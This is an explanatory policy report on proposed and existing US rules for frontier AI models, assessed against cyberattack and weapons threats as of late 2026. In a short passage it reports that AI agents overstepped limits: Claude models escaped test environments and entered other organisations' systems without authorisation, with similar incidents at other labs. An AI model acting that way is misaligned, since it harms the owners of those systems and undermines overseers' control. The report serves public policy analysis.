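# Whether stricter US regulation of frontier AI would protect the country from cyberattacks and weapons development

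## The question, and the US rules in force in December 2026

US officials, AI companies and security researchers disagree over whether the federal government should place binding rules on the most capable AI models. Supporters expect fewer cyberattacks, fewer attacks on critical infrastructure (the power, water, hospital and banking systems whose failure would endanger the public) and less help for anyone trying to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Opponents expect the rules to slow the people who defend those systems and to help foreign rivals catch up. Others would protect the targets instead of regulating the models. As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute written for these models. It has an executive order, a short accord with six companies, and laws in three states, of which only California's has taken effect.

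### Frontier models and their double use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the best Claude models from Anthropic and GPT models from OpenAI. "General-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing programs and answering questions in biology. Lawmakers need something they can measure, and the states have mostly chosen the amount of computing used in training. New York counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The amount of computing is a rough proxy for ability, whereas the federal executive order relies on a direct test of what a model can do.

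The difficulty with any rule is that the dangerous abilities are also the useful ones. An engineer protecting a bank asks a model to find a vulnerability (a flaw in software that someone can abuse) in the bank's code and show that it is real, which often means writing an exploit (working code that abuses the flaw). A thief wants the same things from the model. Their actions differ only afterwards, when the engineer writes a patch and the thief breaks in. The same problem arises in biology, where a question about how a virus gets past the immune system may come from a vaccine designer or from someone who wants to do harm, and the wording can be identical.

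Developers have two partial solutions. They add safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) to try to stop harmful use, but these inevitably block some legitimate engineers as well as criminals. They also use trusted access, which gives a less restricted model only to vetted organisations, usually defenders. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model, first for a small group that included big technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic added another 150 organisations in June 2026.

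### Who might do harm, and where a rule could act

The debate concerns several threats. Hackers working for foreign governments spy on American networks or prepare to disable them, and they have the skill to steal AI models. Criminals, who attack for money, are far more numerous and mostly less skilled. They may therefore gain more uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Terrorists seeking biological, chemical or nuclear weapons usually lack expertise, and some people worry that a model could supply it.

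The remaining threat is that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, may break into a system that nobody asked it to enter. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar test incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

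A rule can act at six points:

- Security of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, bears mostly on foreign states, because whoever steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.
- Testing before release could reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists by finding harmful abilities before they do, and could catch an agent's habit of breaking in if testers look for it.
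- Control over who gets access works against criminals and would-be weapon makers, who could otherwise simply open an account.
- Incident reporting helps most with runaway agents and with criminal campaigns that move from one company's model to another's, since one developer's report can warn the rest.
- Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent criminal misuse and agent break-ins, though it leaves a foreign intelligence service untouched.
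- A power to halt could stop an agent or a newly discovered form of misuse after release, but it cannot call back weights that someone has already downloaded or stolen.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It treats advanced AI models as both a danger and a tool for defence. It opens by saying the government will not stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation", then acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security considerations. Section 2 covers the government's own defences and gives agencies 30 days for most tasks, including setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government and infrastructure networks, must also make it easier for rural hospitals, community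 banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate".

Section 3(a) requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, has only a consulting role. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold.

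Clause (b) creates a voluntary framework, which developers may join or leave without legal penalty. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure. The 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*, which may be well before the public sees it, although news reports tend to describe the period as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum period and no consequence if officials dislike what they find.

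Both sides of the regulation debate quote clause (c), under which nothing in the section may be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause withholds that authority but does not stop Congress from creating a licensing system, and section 5 leaves intact whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. One law-firm analysis in the National Law Review therefore slightly overstates the clause's effect by calling it an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing.

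Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It targets users and does not mention model developers. It is also poorly suited to cases where an AI agent breaks in without being asked, because the main federal computer-crime statute requires knowing or intentional access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the whole arrangement as in line with the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, now with a focus on cybersecurity and national security.

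The framework followed in early August, and the administration chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that no one was obliged to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. Public information about it comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees may use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

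The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the time that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. For now, the one federal review process applies to the models that are already easiest to control, since their developers keep the weights and can change or withdraw the service.

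It is harder to judge how voluntary the framework is in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, found it still unpublished in mid-October, with the range of covered models unclear, and considers it a de facto licensing system. An episode in September gives that view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on 22 September, and Politico's sources said the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep them from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* relayed the report, along with a senior official's remark that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed it. If the report is right, the government already has a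 say in who sees a model and when, at least with companies that want its goodwill, though a company that refused its request would break no law.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The accord commits each company to four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* gives most of the wording.

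In the bottom layer, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Above that, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems the team finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. At the top, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed.

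The accord covers more subjects than the executive order because it includes biology, chemistry and the company's own runaway agents, though it does not list nuclear or radiological weapons. It has no means of enforcement. It creates no regulatory requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The government appoints no auditor and the text sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company chooses its own auditor and, for now, its own tests. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

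The accord had no deadlines until December. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* summarised the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. None of these deadlines has arrived, so the accord has so far added only a schedule to existing regulation. In the same statement, the White House repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

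### The state laws

Legal duties on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish and maintain a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. Every frontier developer will have to publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also register, publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic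 risk from models in internal use. Current guidance requires these summaries quarterly. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) adds that the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and that a company has 24 hours to alert public-safety authorities when an incident carries an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is less than 0.6% of any large developer's annual revenue.

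The law's definitions matter for national security, and they are narrower than the headlines suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which quotes them, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. An ordinary ransomware attack on one hospital would rarely reach those thresholds. An attack in which human criminals direct the model at each step would seem to fall outside the cyber part of the definition.

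Theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This condition is poorly suited to defence against foreign states, because the country should learn that a rival has stolen a model before anyone gets hurt. Loss of control over a model is reportable under the same condition, so the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed might not have qualified as loss of control. Reports to the state are exempt from its public records law.

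Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and adds independent safety audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a developer to get government approval before release. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is considering adding an emergency "kill switch" to isolate or shut down a model that is out of control, which would come closer to a power to halt.

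### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law, a doctrine called pre-emption. For more than a year, the technology industry and the Trump administration have tried to use it against state AI rules. Congress first refused on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

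The administration then tried to override state AI laws by executive action. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. A White House legislative framework in March 2026 sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law without a statute. No court has yet ruled for the administration on this point.

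Pressure has still had some effect. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a milder one in May, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

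In Congress, the scope of pre-emption has shrunk with each draft. A House discussion draft in June would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, which could have covered the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three laws. On 19 November the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Trahan may go ahead without the bill's Republican co-author, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

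Panelists in Washington were still debating federal pre-emption of state AI laws on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposed broad pre-emption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Cyberattacks and weapons are the clearest examples of such risks, so even a defender of state authority wants federal action on them, though the state laws remain in force until that happens.

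### What would count as stricter, and as an improvement

Regulation counts as stricter here if it binds developers beyond the current rules, which consist of a voluntary federal review for closed models, an accord without penalties, and state duties to publish and report. Examples would include a legal standard for guarding model weights, compulsory review before release, and a federal power to stop a dangerous model. Writing the September accord into law word for word would also qualify, because companies could then face penalties for ignoring it. A federal statute could also weaken the current rules if it replaced the state laws with lighter duties.

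A stricter rule improves national security if it leads to fewer or less harmful attacks, after accounting for its effects on defence. For example, a rule might keep a new model from criminals for a month, but also from engineers who would have used it to repair a hospital's software. The harm from delaying the repair could be greater than the benefit of delaying the criminals. The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, is the closest thing to a test of how much withholding a model harms defence. The net effect is harder to estimate for weapons, because attacks are rare and a single one could do enormous harm. A rule against weapons development might be worth having even if it prevented no identifiable attack in an ordinary year.

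## The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules include consumer groups, members of Congress from both parties and the heads of some large AI companies. They disagree about how strict the rules should be but give the same few reasons for them. On 16 September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI", set by the government instead of the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026) and signed it along with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others.

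### The argument

The case for a federal law has five premises.

1. Developers do not bear the full cost of an attack. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the patients and the hospital suffer most of the harm. The developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but it still has reason to spend less on prevention than the public would want. Economists make the same case for regulating pollution. The coalition's version is blunter: AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".
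2. Competition punishes the firm that waits. A developer that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose business to one that does not. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If they would all prefer to go slower but none dares to do so alone, a rule that binds every company solves their problem.
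3. Only the government holds classified knowledge of threats. Intelligence agencies learn which American networks foreign hackers are trying to enter, and how. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.
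4. A voluntary scheme fails with the one firm that declines. An attacker needs only one capable model, and will look for the least guarded. The coalition complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".
5. A delay before release gives defenders time to patch. Engineers who get a model early can use it to find and repair flaws before criminals can use it to find the same ones. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos applied this idea without any law requiring it.

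If all five premises hold, Congress should make developers submit their models for government review before release. However, a bill can rest on only some of them. The premises about cost and competition explain why companies would do too little by themselves. Classified knowledge is a reason for the government, rather than a hired auditor, to check the models, and the need to patch is a reason to check them before release.

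### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would make the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 mandatory and broaden what it covers. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

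The bill's reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would therefore close a gap in the executive order, which tests only for hacking ability. MeriTalk's account of the capabilities under review does not mention nuclear weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take up to 30 more. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it. This is close to a veto, because the model would stay off the market if the agency asked for a change the developer could not make. If the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer may deploy anyway. The deadline protects companies from an agency that stalls, but it also means a dangerous model could be deployed because the NSA was too busy to review it. The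 bill's value therefore depends heavily on how many reviewers the NSA can spare.

The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. Gottheimer hopes the next Congress will begin with national security and critical infrastructure.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, regulates how a company manages its risks and does not require review of each release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The bill uses the same computing threshold as New York's law, more than 10^26 operations in training, and adds duties as the developer gets bigger. Size depends on how much the developer and its affiliates earned in revenue, and how much they spent to develop, train, secure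 and evaluate AI, over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Size over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
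| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If someone trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the department would have to wait for Congress to amend the law.

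The bill defines a catastrophic risk almost as New York's law does, as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the same thresholds (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage) through weapons assistance, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or escape from control. The main difference is that the federal bill covers any weapons assistance that is not publicly available, and adds cyber weapons to the list. An attack in which human criminals direct every step could therefore count, provided the model gave them help they could not have found elsewhere. The bill is also better suited to dealing with foreign espionage, because a developer would have to report the theft of model weights, or loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody had been hurt.

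Each of the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The organisation would report to the developer and the government together, at least every six months.

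These organisations would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison is difficult because it could mean weighing faster drug research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and two competent organisations could easily disagree. The bill leaves the method to regulations and to each organisation's own plan.

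If the organisation decides that a model fails this standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary may issue an emergency order with or without a referral. An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, either completely or only for certain users and purposes.

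The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order needs only a preliminary determination, takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lapses after at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can extend it only by making a new finding each time. Courts could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order but could not otherwise suspend it, while the federal district court in Washington could review a final order.

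The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that a model poses a present risk even if no one is preparing an attack. Courts might read the definition more narrowly.

A developer that fails to publish, report or submit to assessment could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. The maximum for disobeying an emergency order is $10 million a day, so a company that defied a final order for its full 90 days could owe $900 million. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed such an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. However, it would bind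 only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to others who already have the weights.

The bill would reduce federal power in one respect, by making the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under the bill, Anthropic could challenge a similar action if the government justified it by citing such a risk.

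The protections would also take time to come into effect. Safety frameworks and audits would start a year after enactment at the earliest. Commerce has up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers do not have to hire a verification organisation until a year after the first one is licensed. If the department took the full 180 days, assessments by these organisations would begin at least a year and a half after the bill became law. The emergency power has no waiting period.

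Some people who want binding rules oppose the bill because it would pre-empt state laws. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the pre-emption clause is aimed at the three state laws already enacted. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing ties pre-emption to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duty to publish, states would still be unable to impose their own. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI raised a similar objection to the bill's forerunner, the Great American AI Act. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful overall as written because of its sweeping pre-emption.

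The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The Senate bills

Binding rules for these threats have had Republican support. In 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined two Democrats and an independent in proposing a Commerce Department office to guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from advanced AI, according to Senator Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

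Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has led the more recent effort. His Secure AI Development Act, from July 2026, would require government testing of frontier models before deployment but leave the reporting of safety incidents voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Bill text that Senator Warner's office (2026) posted that month defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a capable model even if it used little computing, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until someone had tested the model.

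PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported that Warner then introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Warner's office. The objection blocked the request, and senators did not vote on the bill itself. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, adds that Warner expected Congress not to return until after the election and promised to keep pushing the bill.

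Cruz had been working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft from the Senate negotiators would have given AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. These terms suggest that Cruz opposed Warner's bill without opposing all binding rules. But the talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress.

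Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October under which independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing covered models. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, she also proposed a secure line to China for AI emergencies, and she could return as the committee's chair now that Democrats have won the Senate. Lau and colleagues count 56 seats for the Democrats, who would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", could still veto the bill.

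### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In June, Amodei responded to the executive order by proposing compulsory third-party testing. He went further on 30 November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the plan would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it judged the model unsafe. Evaluators with "employee-like access" would also work inside the companies.

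The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Amodei worries that AI systems could improve one another too quickly for people to keep control. The wait applies to use inside the company, so it would not by itself keep a model from customers. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

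Some safety researchers consider the plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict what dangers a model might pose.

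OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company has also backed mandatory outside audits at state level. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

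Anthropic has lobbied Congress for a narrower proposal than the one in Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* relayed the details of the draft bill, which Politico described in October. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would examine each developer periodically. If it saw a threat of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, it would have 72 hours to tell the department. Commerce would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the court reviews the decision later. The sequence could matter a great deal if criminals were already using the model. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated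 since June.

### Kill switches and a ban on superintelligence

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a similar duty in the AI Emergency Button Act, but his bill would let the company decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy sought unanimous consent for his bill on 16 September, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence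 risks* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for people who develop superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, as quoted by WLRN, defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. AI models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks, so the ban's reach would depend on how many tasks a system had to master to meet the definition.

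| Proposal | Threats | Trigger | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | Developer must generally follow NSA recommendations | Up to 60 days before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Those weapons plus nuclear and cyber weapons; autonomous attacks; loss of control | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | None routinely; orders last 45 days, then 90 at a time |
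| Amodei's November plan | Dangers from the most advanced models, including AI that speeds up AI development | Training, internal use or release | Government can block an unsafe model | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next |
| Anthropic's October draft | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Threat of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Judge can halt a release | None routinely |
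| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that escape control or could cause catastrophic harm | Developing an advanced system | Developer must be able to shut it down | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of human control | Developing superintelligence | Permanent ban | Pause on advanced AI until federal rules exist |

### Which premises the proposals need

The value of the American AI Security Act depends most on whether NSA reviewers have classified knowledge of attack methods that private testers have never seen. If they do, they may find dangers that everyone else would miss. Otherwise, the bill mostly moves the same tests to a different office and makes developers wait for the results.

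The 60-day delay in this bill would give defenders only limited help with patching. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would spend that time examining the model. Hospitals and software makers could not use the model during the review, so they could repair only the flaws that the NSA found and passed on. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret. The executive order handles this better because it provides early access for trusted partners, although only if the developer agrees. A statute that combined compulsory review with early access for defenders would make much better use of the delay.

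The FRONTIER Act could be carried out without classified knowledge, because it relies on private organisations and does not itself require their staff to hold security clearances. Gottheimer's doubts about private testers therefore apply to it directly. The Act also gives defenders no head start, because a developer may publish its report and release the model on the same day. It rests mainly on the assumption that companies will neglect risks unless an outsider checks them, which follows from the claims about cost and competition.

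Yet the bill does little to shift the cost of an attack onto the developer. It penalises a company only for breaking its duties or defying an order. A company that complied fully would owe nothing under the bill if criminals used its model to black out a city. The verification organisations would be immune from suit unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The duty of care in the Senate draft addresses this problem more directly.

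Amodei's plan depends mainly on the claim that competition makes AI companies wait less than they think wise, and Anthropic's own conduct is mixed evidence for it. Amodei says the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No law required this, so competition does not make waiting impossible. But six weeks is shorter than the 60 to 90 days he would make every company wait before using new models in AI development, which is consistent with the claim.

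If the penalties were large enough, all the bills would solve the problem of the American firm that declines, but none would bind a developer in China that stayed out of the US market. Gottheimer's companion bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading one.

The kill-switch bills depend on someone choosing to use the switch in time. In Kennedy's version the developer decides, but it would lose revenue from a shutdown and would not bear all the harm from carrying on. This is a reason to give the decision to somebody else. The ban on superintelligence needs a stronger premise than any of the five: that no safeguards or testing could make such a system acceptable. The ban would do little about a criminal who uses an existing model, although its pause would hold back more capable models.

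### The charge of regulatory capture

Opponents often suspect that large AI companies support regulation because it would shut out their rivals. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of startups and small AI companies called the American Innovators Network, told legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement". Small companies would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists.

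Supporters reply that the rules do not apply to smaller companies. The Illinois bill covers developers with revenue above $500 million, and OpenAI argued that limiting it to the most capable models would let smaller firms thrive. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of developers that had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model would have few duties. The reply is convincing as far as the cost of audits goes.

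This argument is less convincing for compulsory review before release, which delays new models. While the NSA examines a new model for 60 days, an established company can keep selling its previous one, but a newcomer waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell.

Bullock makes a different accusation, which the size thresholds do not address. Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is the October draft, which would override certain state laws and prevent the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. In Bullock's account, a large company gains from a weak federal law because it replaces stricter state laws. Westover and Sheffield have a related worry, that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

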